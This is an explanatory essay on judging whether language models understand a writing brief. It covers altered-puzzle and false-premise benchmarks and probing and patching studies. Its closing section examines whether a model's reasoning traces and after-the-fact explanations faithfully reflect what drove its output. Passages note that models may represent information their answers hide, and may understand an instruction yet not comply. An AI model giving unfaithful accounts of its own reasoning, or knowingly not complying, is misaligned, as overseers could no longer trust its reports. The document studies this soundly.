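T0++, a model trained on many written instructions, could do the task without examples. When the question in the template was whether the text was grammatical, T0++ scored 78% on the implication task, the same as with a proper question. If it had followed the instruction, it would have scored only 52.7%, because all the sentences were grammatical. It was apparently doing the task it expected, much as a model might write a closure notice after being told that the chimes are back. But the instructions did affect T0++,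 which was the only model tested whose accuracy differed significantly between proper instructions and every other category.

The comparison with people was still an assumption. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* and found that people also ignore irrelevant instructions and do the underlying task well. But when the instructions were misleading, people followed them and the models did not. So ignoring the remark about bonito flakes is not evidence of poor comprehension, but ignoring the question about grammar still is.

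These are early models, and developers have since put far more effort into training models to follow instructions. Later studies find that models do respond to the meaning of a request, though how much varies widely, and that they can still do a familiar task instead of following an unfamiliar instruction.

### Dividing the variation between intent and phrasing

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, turned the idea of matched edits into a measurement. They asked questions with a numerical answer, changed either the intent or the phrasing, and calculated how much of the variation in the answers came from each. If v is the answer, I the intent and p the phrasing, then

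Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

The first term is the variation between the average answers for different intents, the second is the variation between phrasings of the same intent, and the third is the variation between repeated answers to identical wording. Kunievsky and Evans divide each term by the total and call the resulting shares purpose sensitivity, articulation sensitivity and model uncertainty. They also report purpose sensitivity as a fraction of the first two shares combined, which leaves out model uncertainty.

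In an invented example, a reply scores 1 if it is a practical notice and 0 if it is a meditation. When the purpose is to help people plan, one phrasing produces notices 90% of the time and another 70%. When the purpose is to enjoy the quiet, both phrasings produce notices 20% of the time. The averages for the two purposes are 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 from the overall average of 0.5, so the first term is 0.3² = 0.09. The middle term is (0.1² + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.005, because the phrasings differ only under the planning purpose. The last term is the average of p(1 − p) over the four phrasings, where p is now the share of notices, and it equals 0.155. The total is 0.25, of which purpose accounts for 36%, phrasing for 2% and randomness for 62%.

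In the real study, each of 15 everyday questions came in three versions with different intents, such as moving 150, 500 or 1,000 boxes. Each version had 50 phrasings, which GPT-4o-mini produced by translating the question through two other languages and back into English. Each model answered every phrasing 50 times, so it gave 7,500 answers per question. The table averages the published shares over the 15 questions.

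| Model | Purpose | Phrasing | Randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8% | 5% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 5% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 6% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 8% | 67% |

Phrasing usually mattered little. The models differed mainly in how far their answers followed the intent, and this depended heavily on the question. When the question was how many trucks to rent, the number of boxes explained 80.5% of the variation in the largest Llama model's answers but only 2.4% in the 8B model's. Much of the variation was random because many questions left the model to make its own assumptions about things like traffic or the size of a box.

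A high purpose share doesn't mean the answers are right. A model that recommended fewer trucks for more boxes could score well, because the formula measures whether the answers change, not whether they change in the right direction. The share also depends on the edits chosen. Comparing 150 boxes with 1,000 will usually produce a larger share than comparing 150 with 160. Purpose shares are therefore useful for comparing models on the same questions, but they don't measure a model's general level of understanding.

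Prose can rarely be reduced to one number, but Kunievsky and Evans provide a version for categories that uses entropy instead of variance. It extends the earlier formula for how much a text depends on its brief by separating the effect of intent from the effect of phrasing. An editor would still have to sort the replies into categories, such as notices and meditations, and much of the result depends on how the editor sorts them.

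### Familiar puzzles with a different answer

Closure notices are familiar, so when the brief is changed in an ordinary way, a model may pass the test by switching from one stock notice to another. Altered puzzles make this harder because they still strongly suggest the original answer, which is now wrong.

For *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), Jang, Kim and colleagues wrote 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. In one original puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows as a Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. One model reinterpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the Fibonacci numbers anyway.

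The researchers tried to determine whether a model had missed the new condition or had noticed it and ignored it. A language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer's reasoning and judged whether they took the condition into account. The researchers then calculated accuracy only for the answers that passed this check. The table shows the puzzle results for four models that can answer either directly or after extended reasoning.

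| Model | Condition registered, direct | Condition registered, reasoning | Then correct, direct | Then correct, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 96% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 97% | 74% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 94% | 70% | 69% |

With extended reasoning, the Qwen models registered the condition more often but got only about half as many of those puzzles right. Gemini hardly changed. The Qwen models resemble a writer who repeats that the notice is for engineers and then advises them to set an alarm. Such a model has processed the words of the request but doesn't use them to work out its answer.

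The 80 puzzles come from only ten ideas, so they are less varied than 80 unrelated puzzles would be. The models may also have some reason to suspect a mistake when a person types "permanently infertile" in a famous puzzle about breeding, and Jang and colleagues agree that suspecting an error isn't always wrong. When they added reminders to follow the problem as written, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on one set of altered mathematics problems rose from 30.6% to at most 40.5%. The model scored 85.5% on the originals, so suspected typing errors probably explain only part of the drop.

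A model that understands its brief should accept an instruction that is merely unusual, such as one involving infertile rabbits, and question one that can't be true, such as one about repairing a clock on 30 February. These puzzles test the first ability and the impossible date tests the second, so an editor can learn more by using both.

Fascendini and colleagues ran a newer test with nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 30 well-known riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation because Monday is the next day.

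| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their mistakes on the altered riddles, the models invented a trick that wasn't there. People made the opposite mistake more often, giving literal answers to genuine riddles. The human scores show that most of the altered questions were clear enough for someone reading them for the first time.

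The researchers also tested for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised and less likely to solve its altered version. This is good evidence that familiarity caused at least some of the errors.

None of the nine models used extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to the models as people often use them. Jang and colleagues found that reasoning tended to make older models worse at this kind of problem, but it may help or hurt newer ones. The average also hides large differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, switched to a literal approach on most of the altered riddles.

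Other tests suggest that copying a remembered answer is only part of the problem. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs factual documents with fictitious ones that need the same reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 15.7% on the fictitious versions, yet the wrong answers rarely repeated the real facts. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) removed examples from 53 puzzles in which the solver has to figure out how an unfamiliar language works. Three leading models sometimes gave answers that nobody could derive from the remaining examples. They might have remembered the published solution or relied on patterns from better-known languages, and the study doesn't separate the two. An editor can run a similar test by adding an invented village custom that no model will have read about to the brief, then checking whether the notice follows the custom or reads like a typical notice.

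### Briefs that contain a mistake

The missing date and the impossible date should both make a careful writer stop, but they test different things. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that models tend to check when a request has a gap, but tend to adopt a false premise if they can use it to answer. An equally unsupported premise that they could not use did not have the same effect. A model might therefore ask for a missing start date but still calculate six weeks from a false one.

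That study used premises that were unsupported but contradicted no known fact, which makes the models' behaviour easier to defend. If the brief states that someone will ring a handbell at noon instead, the model can't check this and the person writing the brief presumably knows, so the model is right to accept it. But the model already has the information it needs to reject a date that doesn't exist.

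Models vary widely in how they handle false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on people's own devices with 110 questions that contained false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model invented an answer 69.1% of the time. Comparable small models from the Gemma, Llama and Ministral families did so about 26%, 13% and 7% of the time. The on-device model wrongly refused only 0.7% of the study's 150 ordinary questions. Controls like these are essential because a model that questioned every date would always catch 30 February, but would also question valid dates like 3 March.

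Real questions contain subtler mistakes. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rested on a false assumption. The five models it tested answered the flawed questions as fluently as the sound ones. Given one random question of each kind, choosing the one with the higher model confidence would pick out the sound one between 49% and 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound helped only a little. On average, Qwen2.5-7B rated the sound questions 0.93 for soundness and the flawed ones 0.84. An editor therefore can't expect a model to sound hesitant when the brief is wrong.

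Even when a model objects, the reader may miss it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that models respond to factual errors ambiguously and ineffectively. For example, a model might write 30 February in a notice and add at the end that readers should "confirm the dates locally". Scorers need a rule for such replies before they start, and the fairest one is probably to ask whether the editor would have known from the reply that the date was wrong.

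### Meaning that only some readers should catch

Some briefs ask the model to imply something without stating it. Suppose the repairs are late because the parish council lost the paperwork, and the vicar wants regular churchgoers to infer this but doesn't want to give the council anything to complain about. The model would have to consider what each group of readers already knows, as well as keep the right nouns and dates.

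*Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) presents four tests of this ability. In the two games and a story-writing task, a writer has to be understood by some readers and not by others. The writer succeeds only if the readers who work out the meaning are exactly the intended audience. This is an attractive way to judge a text because it measures what readers took from it, not whether it sounds subtle.

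One game is based on the board game *Dixit*. A model gives a clue to a picture and scores if some, but not all, of the other three players pick the right picture. The models often gave clues that were too easy. All three other players picked the right picture 72% to 76% of the time for five of the models, 59% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had the best overall score, and 52% for Gemma-3-27B. For a picture of a dragon with several heads, GPT-5 offered "Too many heads of department", which gave the picture away.

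The models improved when the researchers gave two players the same set of stories and told them so. The more advanced reasoning models' share of obvious clues fell by 30% to 50%, because these models could allude to a story that the other players had never read. When the researchers didn't mention that another player had the same stories, the models' reasoning almost never showed that they had worked this out.

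In the hardest test, the model writes as an author under censorship, producing up to ten stories about a banned subject. A critic should recognise the subject, but an inquisitor should mistake each story for praise of the state. GPT-5 did best, averaging 2.2 successes out of ten, compared with 0.4 for a control that wrote only approved stories. Each of GPT-5's successes was something like an official manual rather than a story, and the critic read it as parody.

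Another of the four tests reversed the roles and asked models to interpret allegories of historical events. Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the event 26% of the time when it read as a literary critic. It reached 73% when the prompt made it a historian, told it to look for historical connections and added the reader's name. Much of its apparent failure to understand the allegories apparently came from not looking for historical meaning without a hint.

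The study has no human comparison, and *Dixit* is difficult for people too. Newer models have come out since its experiments ended. A model can understand exactly what the vicar wants and still lack the skill to do it, as with writing a sonnet to order. An obvious clue is therefore weaker evidence of misunderstanding than a phone alarm for the engineers, because leaving out the alarm takes no skill.

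### When a result is hard to interpret

Passing these tests doesn't prove comprehension, because a model can learn to respond to an edit as a pattern. Researchers designed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of paired sentences, to prevent this. In one pair, a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" removed in one sentence and repaired in the other. Changing that word changes what "it" refers to, which should require common sense to work out. But people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, and a model can choose the right answer from that pattern alone. Ananya describes a check in which the model RoBERTa received nonsensical versions of the sentences and still chose the expected answer at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

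Webson and Pavlick therefore call sensitivity to an instruction's meaning "necessary—but not sufficient" for understanding. An investigator can make the pattern explanation less likely by combining edits, for instance by telling the repair firm that the chimes have already returned, and by writing new edits, since published ones may be in the training data. As with Block's machine, handling many unfamiliar combinations through stored patterns would take an implausibly large store, but success on any number of them would not rule the explanation out.

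An AI scorer can introduce its own errors. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* warns that AI judges inherit the weaknesses it describes, so a judge might read "six weeks from 30 February" and mark the notice as complete. Kunievsky and Evans used GPT-4o-mini to write the paraphrases, check that they kept the same meaning, and extract the numbers from the answers. If the model misses a shift in meaning when it writes a paraphrase, it may miss it again when it checks one. Ahuja and colleagues also used models as players, and a clue that is obvious to a model might not be obvious to people. An easy safeguard is to include a few deliberately faulty notices and see whether the judge catches them.

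It can also be unclear whether the model or the brief is at fault. The repair-firm brief doesn't mention what the engineers need to plan, and they presumably already know that the clock won't chime. A model that writes something vague might have misread the request, or it might have understood it but had too little information to be specific. Webson and Pavlick raise two further possibilities: the model may understand an instruction but be unable to do the task, or it may understand and not comply. The editor could test for the first with an easier task, such as showing the model two finished notices and asking which one suits the engineers. If it chooses correctly but still can't write one, its difficulty is probably with the writing.

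When a brief is ambiguous, it is best to compare the model's answer with those of a few people who haven't seen the marking scheme. If three villagers write three different letters to the repair firm, the editor should rewrite the brief before blaming the model.

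## Look inside the model for the request and the plan

Two models can give the same replies to every version of the church-clock brief and still produce them in different ways. One might include an end date because of the planning clause, and the other because closure notices usually have one. Their replies would differ only on a brief nobody has tried yet. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the difference directly by recording and changing the numbers the model computes to produce each word.

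Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or by remembering a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model does both at once.

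They also found a feature that responds when the model has to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended, without any explicit instruction to add. A model that writes "14 April" in a notice may also have calculated the date, which would be a better sign of understanding than copying it from a stock notice. But a model can calculate the date without representing why residents want it.

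### Probing for the purpose of a brief

A language model processes text in layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called its internal state, for every token. The state at one token can depend on the states at earlier tokens but not later ones, so the state at the end of the brief can contain information about the whole request.

A probe tests whether a particular piece of information is there. To look for the purpose of a notice, an investigator could proceed as follows:

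1. Write several hundred briefs about different services, half of them meant to help people plan and half meant to help them enjoy a change.
2. Run the model on each brief and record its internal state at the last token, at one chosen layer.
3. Fit a simple classifier that predicts the purpose from those numbers.
4. Test the classifier on briefs with new wording and new services.
5. Shuffle the purposes at random and repeat the procedure, which should bring the classifier down to guessing.
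6. Fit another classifier to plain word counts from the same briefs, and compare the two.

The usual classifier is a logistic regression:

P(planning | h) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the internal state, and w and b are numbers found by fitting. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it has little capacity to work out the purpose itself. Many of the planning briefs will contain the word "plan", so if the probe does no better than the word counter, it may have detected only that the internal state still encodes the words the model read.

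### Patching to see what the text depends on

Patching tests whether the information affects the reply. The investigator needs two briefs that differ only in purpose and are the same length, so that their tokens line up.

1. Run the model on the planning brief and save its internal states.
2. Run it on the brief about enjoying the quiet, and count how many replies are practical notices.
3. Run the second brief again, but replace the states at chosen tokens and layers with the saved ones.
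4. Count the practical notices again.

The effect is the share of the original difference that the patch carries over:

effect = (notices after patching − notices before patching) ÷ (notices under the planning brief − notices before patching)

Suppose the model writes practical notices 90% of the time for the planning brief and 20% of the time for the other. If patching raises the 20% to 76%, it closes 56 points of the 70-point gap, an effect of 80%. The investigator should also run two controls. Patching in states from a paraphrase with the same purpose ought to change very little. Making random changes of the same size tests whether any large disturbance makes the model default to a notice.

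Lindsey and colleagues used a form of patching on the Dallas example. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", so its answer depended on the intermediate step.

A probe alone can't establish that dependence. *Where's the Plan?*, by Ma and Rui, examined rhyming couplets written by Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe at the end of the first line could detect information about the coming rhyme, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched the models, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. Part of the explanation may be that the second line has to rhyme with the word the model has just read, so a probe could succeed by detecting that word's sound even if the model had planned nothing.

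### A topic chosen before the first word

Earlier experiments with open briefs showed that models return to a few subjects. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked at when a model settles on one. They used eight open prompts. One was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the others asked for a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. A post-trained model and its base model each answered every prompt 50 times. On all eight prompts, the post-trained model named fewer different topics than the base model and chose its most common topic more often.

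When nearly all replies to a prompt are about one food, the probabilities must already favour that food strongly before the software draws the first token. But a strong habit would produce the same counts, so this alone doesn't show that the model holds a topic in mind in any useful sense. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore ran two further experiments.

In the first of these, they started the model's answer for it, a technique called prefilling. They matched each open prompt with a specific one of the same length, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting", and took the first few words of the model's own answer to the specific prompt ("Haggis is"). They began a reply to each prompt with those words and measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities over the rest of the reply. In every case, the post-trained model's entropy was higher after the open prompt than after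 the specific one. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because an opening about haggis narrowed the choice of topic that the open prompt had allowed.

Asvin G. and Lindsey take the rise in entropy as a sign that the opening conflicted with a topic the post-trained model had already chosen. The wording may also have contributed, since "Haggis is" is an abrupt way to begin an answer to "Think of a food", whichever food the model was going to choose. They don't report a control with an equally abrupt opening about the model's usual food, which would help separate the two explanations.

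They do offer a partial account of why an unexpected opening would raise entropy. If a token had probability p, its surprise S is −log p. When the model reads that token, its entropy changes from H by an amount ΔH, which roughly follows

ΔH ÷ H ≈ a × (S − H) ÷ H + β

The value of a was similar in base and post-trained models, but β was strongly negative when the post-trained model was answering in a chat and close to zero otherwise. So in an ordinary answer, the model becomes more certain with each token that is about as surprising as expected, and an unlikely token counteracts this. Pushing the internal state along the direction that tracked surprise raised or lowered the entropy accordingly.

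There was also a direction from which one could read the model's entropy itself, and this turned out to be another case of information that the model hardly used. Pushing the state along it, over a range that should have changed the entropy by 0.93 nats, changed it by only 0.04 in chats. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural, about 1.44 bits.)

In the last experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model answered the question and then gave a verdict on whether its answer had been prefilled. They patched only the stored activity at the user's words, which the model uses as it writes.

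| Answer | Usual verdict | Activity patched in | Verdict after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model freely chose a food | Not prefilled | From the haggis prompt | Prefilled |
| The researchers began it with haggis | Prefilled | From the haggis prompt | Not prefilled |

The patch produced the false alarm in all eight subject areas, but in only five when it began at the first token of the answer. The researchers tested the opposite change in the five areas where short openings reliably triggered detection. Before the patch, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards it was 0.16 for the chemical element and below 0.01 for the others.

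The patch changed the verdict even when the researchers applied it after the model had finished its answer and was about to examine that answer. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the stored request only when it needs to give a verdict. The patch also didn't change the verdict through the directions that track entropy and surprise, so the higher entropy after an odd opening and the verdict about that opening have different mechanisms.

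These results are good evidence that the activity at the user's words affects how the model judges its own answer. They are weaker evidence that a particular food was stored there when the prompt left the choice open. The haggis prompt names haggis, so patching in its activity may make the model respond as if the user had asked for haggis, and therefore judge an answer about any other food to be wrong.

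For a given prompt, the model's activity at the user's words is the same in all 50 runs, because nothing is random until the software draws the first token. If 45 replies are about pizza and five are about sushi, that activity can't contain the choice of sushi in those five. Here, "a topic chosen before the first word" can therefore mean at most that the activity contains a strong leaning towards pizza.

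A specific request also overrode the leaning. The same model wrote about haggis when prompted to, with lower entropy than when the researchers imposed the subject.

Most of the detailed experiments used only Llama-3.1-70B, and the comparisons across models used systems well behind the current leaders. The prompts were one sentence long. Asvin G. and Lindsey say they don't know what happens to the effects when a model's own text alternates with documents and search results, as it does when an assistant researches a report.

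### Planning a rhyme

The plan for a rhyme is easier to find because it concerns a single word in a known place. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, rather than only when it reached the rhyme.

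When the researchers suppressed those features and activated one for "green", the probable last word changed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted the comparison "like a", and suppressing them produced a line that led towards "habit" instead.

To see how general this was, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly selected poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time, and usually wrote the rest of the line to fit. In a poem about boxes of books, for example, it described shelves of stories that were "vibrant and green".

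This is strong evidence that a model can prepare for words it has not yet written, but it is less clear how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model hadn't planned or their method missed the features. The method works on a simplified copy of the model, so they checked the results in the original. They say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

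Results from other models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits that resemble those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* applies a stricter definition of planning, which requires one representation to help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changed what they wrote. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

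A newsletter notice has no equivalent of the line break, so an investigator wouldn't know which token to examine. The decision to include a phone alarm could form while the model reads the planning clause, or halfway through the second paragraph. Even finding a clear plan to end with 14 April wouldn't explain why the model included the date.

### Words a model is ready to use

Researchers usually have to work out what a feature represents by reading examples of text that activates it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that translates internal states into lists of words. It starts by calculating how a small change in the state at one layer would affect the model's final state, at the same token and at later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

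J = average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h

Here h is the internal state at the chosen layer. To read a particular state, the researchers compute

readout = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The function norm rescales the result, W converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The highest-ranked tokens are those that this state would, on average, make the model more likely to say. Averaging over many prompts filters out effects specific to one context.

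In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the numbers, but the readout of its internal activity included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. That activity therefore contained information about the model's progress that was missing from its reply.

When they suppressed the representations that the method identifies, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This supports the distinction between fluency and comprehension, since the intervention damaged comprehension but left fluency largely intact. They also compared a post-trained model with its base version and found that post-training made the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appear while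 the model was still reading the user's message. So at least part of a model's response to a brief can form before the reply begins.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares these representations to thoughts that people can describe, such as a plan to go shopping, rather than to the brain activity that controls posture. Gurnee and colleagues limit the comparison to what the representations do.

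An investigator could apply the method to the church-clock brief and look for words that the brief doesn't contain, such as "April" or "alarm". If these ranked highly after the planning clause but not after "so that people can enjoy the quiet", the planning clause would have changed something in the model beyond its record of the words it wrote. Swapping the representations between the two briefs would then test whether those representations affected the reply.

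The readout has acknowledged gaps. The basic version finds only concepts that match a single token, and in roughly the first third of the layers it produces mostly noise. No single token matches an idea like "people who take tablets at noon need another way to tell the time", so the investigator might see "time", "medicine" and "bell" and have to guess how they fit together.

### Separating the form from the topic

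The useful notice and the meditation on silence share a topic but differ in form. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses 450 pairs of prompts that isolate this difference, covering 90 topics in five wordings each. One pair is "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher."

Liu and colleagues first looked for features that were more active in texts with more narrative in them. They defined narrative by three qualities, which two AI judges scored from 1 to 5 in the models' output:

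- *agency*, or how far the text follows characters who act and feel
- *event sequencing*, or how clearly one event follows another
- *world building*, or how vividly the text creates a setting

They then removed the features and had the models write again. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 1,211 features (about 0.1% of the total) lowered the agency score by 1.53 points, while removing the same number of random features lowered it by 0.06.

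The 416 features most closely associated with agency had an even greater effect on stories. The intact model's stories scored 4.05 for agency and its explanations scored 1.78. Without those features, the score for stories fell by 2.38 points, to about the level of an explanation. Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the altered model kept to the topic but did not write a story. Its response began, "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience".

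So in these models, topic and form depend partly on different internal activity. A model that writes a meditation about the clock may have represented the subject of the brief correctly, but something went wrong with the form.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the features represent the *request* for a story. Liu and colleagues found them by having the models read stories, and removing them may have damaged the models' ability to write one. Patching the features only at the words "story" and "explanation" would be a better test of how the model read the request. The models were also small base models, and many features had unhelpful descriptions. In Gemma, one of the features most closely correlated with narrative was labeled "punctuation and sentence endings".

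### When a poor reply hides a represented request

An editor who receives the meditation could also be wrong to conclude that the model never registered the planning clause. Studies of models used as judges have found information inside the models that their answers don't express.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written each of several hundred German texts. The table gives the chance that each method would rank a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one, so guessing would score 50%. The figures for probes and answers are medians, converted from Laubrock's published sensitivity scores.

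| Texts | Probe | Word counts | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat messages | 83% | 89% | 44% | 31% |
| Newspaper articles | 97% | At least 99% | 51% | 44% |
| Textbook summaries | Over 99% | At least 99% | 56% | 49% |

The models often gave the same one-word answer to almost every text, so Laubrock used the relative probabilities of the two answers instead. The post-trained models scored 31% on chat messages, which is worse than guessing. Their internal states distinguished the two kinds of text, but their answers tended to mistake each kind for the other. Post-training lowered sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons with the base models.

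A program that counts words did at least as well as the probes (see the word-count column), which weakens any claim that the models had a deep grasp of authorship. A probe trained on newspaper articles also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round, so it had learned what marks AI text in one collection rather than a general idea of AI authorship.

In a second test, models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, and post-training improved their answers. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers until they were post-trained. Laubrock patched internal states from one version of a model into the other to find where the improvement came from. From about the middle layers onwards, it came from the tokens after the statement, where the model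 prepares its answer, and not from the statement itself. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement also contributed, strongly in one of the four models he traced. Much of the improvement therefore came from a change in how the models used information they already had.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports a similar gap in medicine. The study tested whether 22 open-weight models could grade the evidence behind clinical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. A probe identified the right grade 47.1% of the time (the median across models). When the models stated a grade themselves, the median was 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. That comparison excludes six models that gave no usable grades without examples.

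The 47.1% is slightly below the 48.5% that a program would have scored by always answering "low", because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. Rank correlation is a fairer measure because it gives no credit for a constant answer. The correlation with the true grade was 0.34 for the probe and −0.03 for the models' own statements, so the probe was the better grader of the two, but still a mediocre one.

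It also depended heavily on vocabulary. A classifier based on word counts did better than the probe, and adding the internal states didn't improve its results for any of the 22 models. The probe did no better than chance when Tayebi Arasteh tested it on a grading system it hadn't been trained on. Pushing the internal states along the direction that tracked the grade changed the models' stated certainty no more than pushing them in a random direction did. The models' internal states contained something related to the strength of the evidence, but there is little sign that the models represented the strength itself or used it.

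In both studies, the model gives a one-word judgement, which is a different task from writing a notice. A model that can't state a brief's purpose might still write a notice that suits it. The models were also judging properties of a text they had read, whereas a brief's purpose is part of an instruction, and post-training explicitly teaches models to act on instructions.

The general pattern may still apply to writing. In the altered puzzles described earlier, some reasoning models registered that the rabbits were infertile and then calculated as if they could breed. Using both the probe and the patch would narrow down what had happened with the church clock.

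| Reply | Probe finds the purpose in new wording | Patching in another purpose changes the reply | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | Yes | The purpose shaped the notice |
| Notice | Yes | No | The model represented the purpose but wrote a stock notice |
| Meditation | Yes | No | The model represented the purpose but didn't use it |
| Meditation | No | No | The model may have missed the purpose, or the probe may have |

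By the definition used here, only the model in the first row understood the brief. The failures in the last two rows may need different fixes. If the model represented the purpose without using it, a reminder in the brief or a few examples might help. Laubrock found that 16 labelled examples improved many of the models' judgements but didn't close the gap between the post-trained models and their base versions. If the model missed the purpose, the editor may need to explain it differently.

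The last row can't be conclusive. A probe can fail because it was applied to the wrong layer or token, or because the information is in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

### Long briefs and withheld weights

None of these methods has yet identified the purpose of a long brief. They have worked for a rhyming word, a named food, a state capital, and the difference between a story and an explanation. In each case the researchers knew what to look for and could compare many short prompts that differed only in that respect.

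A parish council might instead send three pages about the clock, with a history of the repairs, a complaint from a resident, a request not to mention the cost and a hope that the notice will calm people down. That brief has several purposes, some unstated and some conflicting. To train a probe, an investigator would need hundreds of comparable briefs and agreement on what each was for, but two careful readers might disagree about the purpose of even this one.

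Patching is no easier at that scale. Swapping the model's internal states across three pages would change everything at once, while swapping them in only one sentence might miss a purpose that the model had put together from several sentences.

People without the weights can repeat some of the work, though they can't probe or patch the model. Counting the topics in 50 replies to an open prompt requires only the replies. If the provider lets users supply the first words of an answer and see the probabilities of the next tokens, they can also check whether an opening like "Silence is" disrupts the predictions of a model that is supposed to be writing a notice.

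They could study an open-weight model instead. Gurnee and colleagues link to readouts for open models on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features, and the article *J-Space* reproduces a small example of their method on an open model. But what they find might not apply to the model that wrote the notice. Ma and Rui found the same readable information in every model family they tested, but found only one model that relied on it.

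Only the developer and people the developer gives access to can study the internal activity of a closed model. Anthropic's studies of Claude are detailed, but Anthropic's researchers chose the examples, and outsiders can't run the same analysis on their own briefs. An editor who uses a closed model can still change the purpose clause and compare the replies.

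## Ask the model to explain its choices and test the explanation

An editor who can't see inside a model can still ask it why it wrote about silence. A true answer would help the editor decide what to do. If the model wrote about silence because residents will miss the chimes, it was responding to the situation in the brief, and the editor may only need to ask for less of the theme. If the word "chime" merely triggered a habit, the theme will probably return in the next notice about the bell, whatever that notice is for. The editor can't tell which happened by rereading the paragraph, because either cause could have produced it.

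The explanation is more text from the same model, and a model can write a fluent explanation as easily as a fluent notice. "I wanted to acknowledge what the village is losing" sounds equally good whether or not it is true. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the choice, but you can't tell from the wording whether it does.

### Three accounts of one paragraph

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they reply. For the church-clock brief, the trace might include the line "Residents will miss the bell, so open with the quiet." The model computes every later token from text that includes the trace, so the trace can influence the notice. But a line in the trace may have no effect on the notice, which may also depend on something the trace leaves out.

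An explanation that the model gives after writing the notice can't have influenced what it wrote. To explain its choices, the model may draw on stored activity from when it wrote the notice, or it may only reread the brief and the notice and suggest a likely reason, which a stranger could do just as well.

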